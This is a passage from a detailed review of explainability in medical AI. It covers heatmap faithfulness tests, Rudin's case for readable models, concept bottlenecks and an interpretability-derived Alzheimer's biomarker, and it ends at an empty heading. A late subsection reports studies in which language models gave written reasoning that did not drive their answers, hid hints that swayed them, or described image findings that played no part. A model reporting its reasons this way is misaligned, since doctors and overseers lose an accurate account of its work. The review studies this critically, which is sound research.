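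Features that match nothing known are the natural place to look for discoveries, but they may be noise. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels for features of a protein-structure model, then turns each label into a falsifiable prediction. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for unknown features in images, with a case study from ecology. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which presents a software library for DNA models, makes a more cautious claim, describing its feature reader as a first step that nobody has yet fully validated as a tool for discovery.

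The best-known claim of a discovery from this approach concerns Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had built Pleiades, a foundation model that reads DNA along with methylation, chemical marks that help control gene activity. With further training, the model could detect Alzheimer's from the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which describes how researchers looked for the basis of these predictions. They found that nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. They had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

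The researchers turned this into a hypothesis that they could test without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate markers. Using data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, they selected 11 markers for a simple statistical model and tested it on 25 people from a separate group:

| Markers in the simple model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
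|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The model with all three did no better than chance on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's. But with only 25 people in the test, the confidence intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so fragment length may not be the better marker.

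Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. In its research post, the company more modestly presents interpretability as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first. That fairly describes what the explanation added. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

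Nobody has yet confirmed the finding independently. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow patients over time. Those studies will need to rule out differences in how blood samples were handled. Fragment lengths can change with how long a sample stands before a laboratory processes it, so a clinic that handled patients' samples differently from healthy volunteers' could create a difference unrelated to the brain.

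## The case for testing or simpler models instead of explanations

A hospital can test a model to find out whether it works, without explaining anything. It can also reject opaque models and use one that people can read directly. Neither approach needs post hoc explanations, but supporters of testing would accept any opaque model that has passed good tests, while supporters of readable models would replace it if a readable one could do the job.

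### Aspirin, lithium and algorithms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should choose algorithms by how well they perform. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that after fifty years of using lithium to stabilise patients' moods they were still unsure why it worked. As Buijsman (2023) sets out the analogy in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, randomised trials are the best reason to choose a treatment, and doctors who relied on a convincing theory instead have sometimes harmed their patients, as with radical mastectomy. A convincing explanation of an algorithm could mislead them in the same way.

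If London is right, preferring readable models can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85. A hospital that picks the readable model can understand how it found those 85, but misses five more cancers in every 100. Some critics have called such a preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge.

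Supporters of testing also interpret the asthma case differently. They argue that the danger came from using the model for a decision nobody had tested it on.

Buijsman objects to comparing algorithms with drugs, because a drug is not a decision. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but she can tell a patient that she is prescribing it because his symptoms match those of people it helped. An algorithm that recommends lithium takes over part of her reasoning, so it should be compared with the psychiatrist rather than the drug. This objection is weaker against software that only reports a finding. A radiologist who relies on a nodule detector can give its test results as her reason, much as the psychiatrist cites the drug's trials. Buijsman also leaves open whether people trust doctors for their reasons or for their record of being right.

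### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the testing position a basis in the theory of knowledge. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not the believer can describe the process. For example, people are justified in believing that they have recognised a friend's face, although they could not say how their brains do it. Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose if a reliable algorithm produced it, and four kinds of evidence bear on whether the algorithm is reliable:

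- how well its results match known solutions and experimental data;
- whether its results reflect real features of the problem or are artefacts of the model;
- its record of success and failure in earlier use;
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that explanations cannot supply this trust. Suppose a heatmap highlights a lung opacity, and a radiologist concludes that the network relied on it. She needs a reason to believe the heatmap. If that reason is another explanation, she needs a reason to believe that one too, and so on without end.

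Buijsman sees no such regress for some methods. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, correctly identifies a change that alters the output, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. A developer can similarly check a heatmap by erasing what it highlights and rerunning the model. So the regress argument shows that explanations need testing, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

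Durán and Jongsma concede that an algorithm's reliability depends on where it is used. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They also concede that doctors can disagree about how to act on a reliable prediction. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both would say they were putting safety first.

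Durán and Jongsma even suggest counting transparency as a further sign of reliability, and call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust does not require it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), their reply to critics later that year, they add that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. But a physician who cannot see the basis for an output can only compare it with her own reading of the case.

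### What a heatmap leaves out

Also in 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised current explanation methods in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but cannot justify its output for one patient. Users too often have no way to tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

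The problem is clearest with heatmaps, which mark the part of an image that influenced a network's output but not the features that mattered there. Cinà and colleagues point out that if a map highlights a kidney on a scan, the radiologist recognises a kidney but does not know whether the output depended on its being one. The network might have responded to the organ's shape, a cyst, the texture of the tissue or something irrelevant in the same place. The radiologist has to guess, and she will probably guess whatever she would have looked for herself, so a map in the right place can make her more confident without giving her any new evidence.

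In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin includes a figure with two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the dog is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, but the two look essentially the same. A researcher who published only the husky map would seem to have explained the classification. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

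Cinà and colleagues accept the point for images but not for health records, where each input already has a meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction rests on a patient's glucose and body mass index can judge whether those are sensible grounds. They also think doctors can report odd explanations they notice in single cases, and that these reports may reveal a wider fault.

Robbins, another philosopher Buijsman discusses, argues that requiring explanations would make machine learning redundant. A doctor can use an explanation only if she already knows which grounds for a decision are acceptable, and programmers could then write those grounds into an ordinary rule-based program. Buijsman answers that people can judge many things that they cannot reduce to rules. For example, they can tell whether someone has identified a cat, and on the right basis, but find it very hard to write down what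 makes something a cat. Researchers turned to machine learning because of that difficulty.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Supporters of testing would keep the opaque model and drop the explanation. Rudin would replace both with an interpretable model, at least for high-stakes decisions where one can perform as well.

Her basic objection is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model exactly, because a readable exact copy would make the original unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether today's patient is in the other 10%.

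An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

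Rudin also denies that opaque models are much more accurate than simple ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three machine-learned rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The longer COMPAS questionnaire also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If staff get each of 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

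She had a similar experience when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it was able to correct problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields because a limited dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models with different structures fit the data about equally well. She calls those that come within a chosen margin of the best the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably includes a readable model, though this is a conjecture about typical data, and she admits that finding the readable model can be computationally hard. Companies that charge for predictions also have little reason to look for a model that their customers could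 copy. She therefore suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how well readable models perform.

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column has a meaning. Researchers have to build interpretable image models in another way because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

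### How readable models produce an output

The simplest additive model is a points score. One that Rudin describes predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets one point for being 18 to 24 at release, one for earlier arrests under a local ordinance, and up to two for the number of earlier arrests. Being 40 or over takes one point away. The published risks fit the formula

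$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1)}},$$

where $s$ is the total. Two points mean a risk of 73%, and minus one means 12%. An algorithm chose the points from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for every item it used, so an item had to improve the predictions enough to earn its place. Caruana's pneumonia model works on the same principle but has curves instead of points.

A concept bottleneck model divides the reading of an image into two stages. A neural network first scores the image for a short list of named concepts, and a simple second stage then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) gives the attraction: clinicians can inspect and check the prediction in terms that mean something to them. In this invented example, the model scores three concepts from 0 to 1 on a chest X-ray:

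| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Blurred heart border | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4.0. The second stage adds a constant of −3, which gives log odds of 1.0 and a pneumonia probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. An enlarged heart lowers the probability here because it suggests heart failure, which can also cloud the lungs.

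If the radiologist sees that the heart border is blurred only because the patient moved, she can set that score to 0, which lowers the log odds to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. A heatmap would not let her correct the model's mistake and see the new prediction.

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. In Rudin's example, which Chen, Li and colleagues built, the network classifies birds. During training it selects typical parts of each species, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph $x$, it measures how closely some part of the picture resembles each prototype $k$ and adds up the weighted similarities $s_k$ to get a score for each species $c$:

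$$\text{score}_c(x)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,s_k(x).$$

A version for mammograms could compare the edge of a mass with the edges of earlier masses whose biopsy results are known. The doctor sees the same similarity scores that the network used, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A recent review of medical imaging, *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger loss of accuracy. The AUC of interpretable models was lower than that of opaque ones by 0.063 in radiology, 0.058 in pathology and 0.071 in ophthalmology. With a gap of 0.06, if each model compared 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the interpretable model would wrongly rank the healthy patient as more likely to be sick in about six more pairs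 than the opaque one. Singh and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a fundamental limit.

The estimate deserves little weight because the review doesn't identify the 31 studies it pooled or name the interpretable models they used. Elsewhere, the review gives logistic regression, decision trees and additive models as examples of interpretable models. If the 31 studies mostly compared these with deep networks, we can infer little from the gap about concept bottlenecks or prototype networks.

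Singh and colleagues also reconstructed the AUC values. AUC is the area under a curve that shows, for every possible threshold, the share of sick patients a model correctly flags and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. They rebuilt each curve from the study's reported sensitivity (the share of sick patients flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). Each such pair gives only one point on the curve, so the AUC depends on the shape assumed for the rest. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, straight lines through the point give an AUC of 0.85, while a smooth curve based on two equally wide bell-shaped distributions gives 0.93. That difference is larger than the gap the review reports, though some of the error would cancel out if the same method was applied to both models.

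Other parts of the review are careless. It reports LIME's faithfulness as 0.81 in its results and as 30–40% a few pages later. It also describes the critique by Ghassemi and colleagues, an opinion article, as an experiment on physicians. Readable models may well be somewhat less accurate in imaging, but this review cannot show by how much.

Concept bottlenecks have another drawback that is easier to establish. Radiologists usually have to label the concepts on the training images, which *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* describes as expensive, slow and hard to scale.

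### Hidden information in the concept scores

A concept score can carry information about something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose some training films have the hospital tag, and the people who check the concepts count any score above 0.5 as a yes. If the network scored an opacity at 0.9 on tagged films and 0.6 on untagged ones, the checkers would correctly count both as a yes, even though the scores also reveal which films have the tag.

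In the pneumonia example, that difference of 0.3 is multiplied by a weight of 3, so it changes the log odds by 0.9. The probability of pneumonia is 0.73 if the patient's film has the tag and would be 0.52 without it, although the yes-or-no answers for all three concepts are the same. The radiologist would see only that the model is slightly less certain about the opacity.

Researchers call this leakage. It can happen when the network is trained to predict the final diagnosis as well as the concepts, because training then favors passing on any information that helps the diagnosis. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop information from leaking in this particular way, but it would also discard real doubt about whether an opacity is there. In its work on artificial benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on leakage by Havasi, Parbhoo and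 Doshi-Velez.

### What tests and readable structures can miss

Defenders of explainable AI agree that models need testing. Cinà and colleagues call testing versus explanation a false choice, since a hospital can ask for both. They doubt that tests are enough, because a test covers only certain patients at a certain time.

A pneumonia study shows the difficulty. One of its researchers recounts in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* that the team pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The network learned to recognise which system an X-ray came from, which improved its predictions for those two systems but not for a new one. Supporters of testing can fairly answer that testing at the new hospitals would expose the problem. But the developer cannot test at every hospital, and any hospital may buy a new scanner soon after its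 test.

The comparison with drugs is also too favourable to the software. A new drug normally has to succeed in randomised trials before doctors can prescribe it, while most imaging software has reached hospitals without one. London's argument gives hospitals a reason to trust software only if it has been well tested, so it doesn't support trusting a product that has never been through a trial. A tablet also has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas the images a model receives vary with the scanner and the staff.

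Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. They would use explanations to reject clinically implausible models before a trial begins.

A different objection to Rudin's readable models is that people can misread them. The asthma rule was clear, but it took doctors who knew about intensive care to see what it meant. Concept names can also be wrong. *AnyBottle* (2026), which tests its method on skin lesions among other things, uses an automated agent to name the concepts and recommends that people review the names before relying on them for important decisions. The method also trains the bottleneck to match an opaque model's behaviour, so the bottleneck can inherit that model's mistakes. The paper warns that a plausible explanation in terms of concepts may win unwarranted trust whether or not it is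 accurate.

Prototype networks have a similar gap, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. A doctor who sees the edge of a mass matched to the edge of an earlier cancer may assume that the match was based on the ragged outline, when it was based on the brightness of the film. Rudin's criticism that heatmaps show which part of an image mattered, but not what about it mattered, also applies here.

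## Do explanations show what the model actually uses?

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, so it can be wrong about the model. Developers auditing a model can handle this better than most people because their next step is to edit the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. A radiologist with a patient waiting cannot run that check. A patient entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to her data is not helped by an explanation that would fit a different procedure equally well. A scientist who bases a hypothesis on such an explanation is testing an idea that did not come from the model.

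Nobody has a list of the features a real network uses, so researchers test a heatmap's faithfulness indirectly. Each of these tests can go wrong in a different way.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, the maps should change when the learned weights are removed. The researchers made maps for a trained image network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

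In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. It gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, as if the digit's shape had mattered.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several of the model's layers were randomized. But the pixels marked as counting for and against "bird" had changed, and a person looking at the map would have noticed the bird and missed that change. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed.

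Passing this test proves little, since a map can change from one wrong picture to another. Failing it is also weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to recognise, and both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. In a picture with only one object, almost any map will highlight that object's edges, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the researcher randomises the weights.

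### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test erases the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's answer changes. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds those pixels first. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used a version that erases pixels in both orders and compares the results:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(b_k-a_k),\qquad w_k=\Bigl(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)^{3}.$$

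Here $a_k$ is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after $k$ of the $n$ steps of erasing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. $b_k$ is defined the same way for erasing the least important pixels. If the map is faithful, the answer should change early when the most important pixels are erased and late when the least important ones are. The weight $w_k$ is larger for early steps, so in a test with 20 steps the first step counts eight times as much as the eleventh.

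An X-ray with grey holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network may change its answer because of the hole rather than the missing lesion. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid the region that radiologists had marked and compared the effect on a chest X-ray model with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset the difference was 0.57 with grey filling and 0.69 with blur, so the direction was the same but the size of the effect depended on the filling. The test can also give good and bad maps similar scores. When they ran an insertion test on an ordinary X-ray classifier, its heatmap scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666.

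Deletion tests can also mislead developers who are looking for shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a good model may need features that carry no information about the diagnosis. Suppose one pixel records tissue plus a translucent watermark, $x_1=t+w$, and a neighbouring pixel records only the watermark, $x_2=w$. The best model computes $x_1-x_2=t$. The second pixel is unrelated to disease, but erasing it damages the prediction, so a deletion test gives a high score to a map that highlights it. The map is faithful to the model, but a developer who took it as evidence of a shortcut and removed the watermark pixel would make the model worse.

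### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can outline a finding on an image, so medical imaging has a way to check heatmaps that most fields lack. In 2021 Arun and colleagues tested eight kinds of heatmap on chest X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. All eight failed at least one of four checks: locating the abnormality, changing when the network's weights were randomized, staying similar when the same network was retrained, and staying similar across network designs. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines for ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located findings less well than a human benchmark, with the largest gaps for small or irregular findings.

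Overlap may be poor because the map misrepresents what the network used or because the network used the wrong part of the image, and the score does not distinguish between the two. For example, if a network bases its answer on the hospital tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score zero.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to separate the two causes. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, and kept a case only if it passed three filters:

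1. The model correctly answered whether a finding was present.
2. Its answer flipped when an image editor redrew the radiologist's box without the finding.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor redrew everything outside the box.

In the remaining cases, the model's output depended on something inside the box, so a map that highlights somewhere else is wrong. The researchers collected 3,940 such cases across six models and tested 11 explanation methods. They scored overlap as the area the map and the box share, divided by the total area they cover together.

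On one of the three datasets, the best existing method scored 39% by marking almost the whole film. The marked area contained 99.9% of the box, but only 39% of the marked area was relevant. When the researchers tuned the cut-off for three other methods, those methods' average overlap across the datasets rose to 25–26%.

Their own method, MedFocus, averaged 38%. It blacks out named anatomical regions one at a time and reports the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. Its lead partly reflects the boxes, because it takes its list of regions from the dataset on which it did best (54% overlap). On a dataset where every method scored low, it reached 14.9%, against 13.6% for the old technique of sliding a blank patch across the image.

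Only 2.3% of the questions passed the filters for one general-purpose model, and 4.9% for a version with medical training. These figures do not measure how often the models use the right part of the image, because the filters also discard cases with wrong answers or poor edits. But so few cases passed that it is unsafe for a benchmark to assume every outline shows what the model used.

For their main test, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of 256 squares of an X-ray in turn, instead of using the outlines, and recorded how much the answer changed. They compared the result with the model's attention map, which shows how much weight the model gives each part of the image while it answers. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, so squares with more weight tended to affect the answer slightly less. On a second dataset, the correlation was about +0.06.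 A model called LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little effect for a map to explain.

The researchers say two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their protocol, which they take as proof that the fault lies in the heatmaps of vision-language models. The localisation figures support this less well than the researchers suggest. The brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the radiologist's outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points more often than in a shuffled comparison. For one fine-tuned MedGemma, the brightest point of a gradient-based map did so 39.7% of the time, 17.1 points above its comparison. The negative correlations are better evidence, though the researchers report none for the classifiers.

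### When methods agree, and what they agree on

A developer who doesn't know which features a model uses might run several explanation methods and trust the results they share. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a bias. Disagreement is hard to interpret because two methods can give different numbers and both be right, as removal and Shapley values did in the earlier example of the tag and the opacity.

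Clark and colleagues found such a bias in February 2026. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained networks under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a shortcut. In the second, half of each had it. In the third, none did. The networks' AUC shows that only those in the first condition came to depend on the shortcut:

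| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to all the networks. The watermark received about twice the average importance in all three conditions, and the most in networks trained without it. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, it should have stood out mainly in the first condition. Whether a test picture contained a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly spread in training explained only 2–3%. The edge detector, which uses no information from the networks, produced similar pictures.

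A second experiment stored colours in reverse, so dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the area less importance with a watermark than without one, while another form of layer-wise relevance propagation still gave it more. A third experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, found that four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, however the network had been trained.

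Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly highlight salient regions, meaning those that are bright or high in contrast. In medical images, lesions often stand out from the tissue around them, so a map that highlights a bright tumour may show what the network used, or the method may highlight anything bright.

The study also casts doubt on the finding that a classifier relied on the copyright tag in horse pictures, since Clark's team used the same explanation method and settings as the horse study. But the evidence for that finding is stronger than they suggest. Of the two classifiers in the horse study, only the one that depended on the tag produced heatmaps that highlighted it, and the test of editing the tag out didn't rely on the heatmaps.

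Another reason not to read the result as total failure is that Clark and colleagues judged the maps by whether the watermark was informative about cats and dogs, not by whether it affected the network. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked pictures, where their AUC fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.85, so the watermark evidently affected their scores and a faithful map should have shown it. The comparison between the first two conditions and the effect of recoding the colours are harder to dismiss. All of these results come from one type of network, small images and default settings.

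### Training a model to give the right explanation

If a network's heatmap highlights the wrong thing, a developer can penalise that during training. Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether this penalty corrects the network or only the heatmap. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They used three shortcuts, each representing a problem in real images: a coloured square in the corner, like a hospital tag; a background associated with the garment; and a tint over the whole picture, like the colour cast of a particular scanner. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, but was random in the main test.

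Guided training adds a second term to the usual loss, with a number $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}.$$

Two of the guides used the heatmap, one by penalising any attribution outside the garment's outline and the other by rewarding a match between the map and the outline. Two more changed the pictures. One added copies with everything but the garment blanked out, and the other covered the garment and trained the network not to answer confidently when it was hidden.

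Guiding the heatmap raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the look of the maps less. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the random-shortcut test, so these gains are probably slightly overstated.

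They also tested directly what the networks relied on, by showing them the garment alone and the shortcut alone. Training on images with the background blanked out most reliably made the networks rely more on the garment when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly matched background. It helped much less when the shortcut was a tint, because blanking the background leaves the tint on the garment.

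With a strongly matched background, training on blanked-out pictures made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but surprisingly, the deletion score for faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. With the corner square, combining all four guides improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and the look of the maps, but faithfulness fell again. The researchers think training moved the maps towards the garment further than it moved the network. Before training, the maps could be highly faithful because they pointed at the square.

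These are toy pictures, and Dembinsky and colleagues call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medicine. Even before those tests are done, a hospital should not treat a heatmap on a lesion as evidence that the network relied on the lesion if the maker trained the product to put heatmaps there.

### Reasons written by a language model

Vision-language models can also write out their reasons before they answer. A model might write that the heart is wider than half the chest, so the patient has an enlarged heart. This text, called a chain of thought, is easier to read than a heatmap, but the model could have reached the same answer without it.

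Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 language models on text-only medical questions. In one test they changed a clinical detail, for example by altering the patient's age or replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. One model, asked about *chronic* mountain sickness, went on reasoning about the acute kind. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually fine, but it is worrying that the reasoning rarely mentioned the new fact.

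Two further tests don't depend on what the text mentions. Deleting or corrupting steps of the reasoning changed the models' accuracy by a median of about zero. Nine models that answered without any reasoning did about as well, with a median difference of 0.4 points. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that writing out the steps often made answers to questions about medical images less accurate. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning only that it does not drive the answer. It might still describe the grounds for the answer correctly or help a doctor check the result.

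Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with models that read images. They took a model's own reasoning about a scan, changed one detail so that the text implied a different answer, and gave it back in two ways. LLaVA-Med switched to the implied answer 33% of the time when the edited text was presented as evidence in the question, and 74% of the time when the same text was inserted as if the model had just written it. For MedGemma, the figures were 56% and 62%. Both models were worst at following changes of side, such as left to right, where a mistake could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. Even when the text was inserted as the model's own, LLaVA-Med followed only 17% of those edits and MedGemma 47%.

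The two studies are compatible. Most of Xu's corruptions left the model free to work out the answer again from the question, while Bhowal and Mahanta gave it reasoning that pointed to another answer and left it no room to reconsider. A model can follow its reasoning when the text forces a conclusion but not need the text in ordinary use. The second experiment also doesn't rule out that a model normally settles on an answer first and then writes reasons to fit it.

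A model's written explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three commercial models medical questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell substantially, and two of the three models almost never acknowledged the hint. Repeating the question does not reliably reveal unfaithful explanations, since *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that a model can answer consistently and still make up its reasoning afterwards.

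Explanations can also describe things that played no part in the model's answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist asked models medical questions with the real image, a blank one or one from another case. They counted how often a model described visual findings even though its answer was the same with all three images. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* explains that a common kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy while weakening the models' use of the image. It gives the example of a system that reports a normal liver on a CT scan when the picture is a chest X-ray.

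*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of written reasons. It used a different test, which was whether a model's explanation helps others predict what the model will do in related cases. On average it did. A doctor who wants to know how a system would treat a slightly older patient could use such an explanation, whether or not the text caused the original answer. But for some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no measurable help. About 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% from small ones were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five of the models making predictions to the wrong answer.

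Most of these tests used small open models or commercial ones that newer releases have replaced, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could settle much of this with images in which they know by construction what the network uses. The pictures with two objects and the garments with a corner square come close. Clark and colleagues also require that the feature that matters not be the most conspicuous thing in the picture, a requirement most earlier benchmarks ignored.

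For chest X-rays, a researcher could print two equally bright tags in the blank margin of each film, one correlated with the diagnosis and one assigned at random. The margin has no tissue for a tag to obscure, so the network would have no reason to subtract either tag. The researcher would erase each tag in turn to confirm that only the first affects the score. A faithful map should highlight the first tag and not the second, and should do the reverse after the researcher swaps the tags' roles and retrains the network. The same design works for written explanations, with two phrases in the patient's notes in place of the tags.

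A method would have to pass this test before anyone could claim that it shows what a network uses. It would also have to work on faint textures and on tints that cover the whole film, which are closer to the changes that disease and scanners cause in real images.

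## Do explanations reveal flaws that nobody suspected?

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap reveals a flaw only if somebody looks at the right image and realises that the highlighted feature shouldn't matter. Confirming a suspected shortcut, such as the hospital tag, is much easier than discovering one nobody suspected.

In some well-known successes, such as the COVID-19 study, researchers suspected their data from the start. In others, explanations revealed flaws that nobody had suspected, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures and the strips of sky around the aeroplanes. These successes can't show how often explanations reveal unsuspected flaws, because when an audit misses a shortcut, the developer usually concludes that the model is sound and nobody writes a paper about it. To count the misses, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves.

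### A tag, a stripe and a blur

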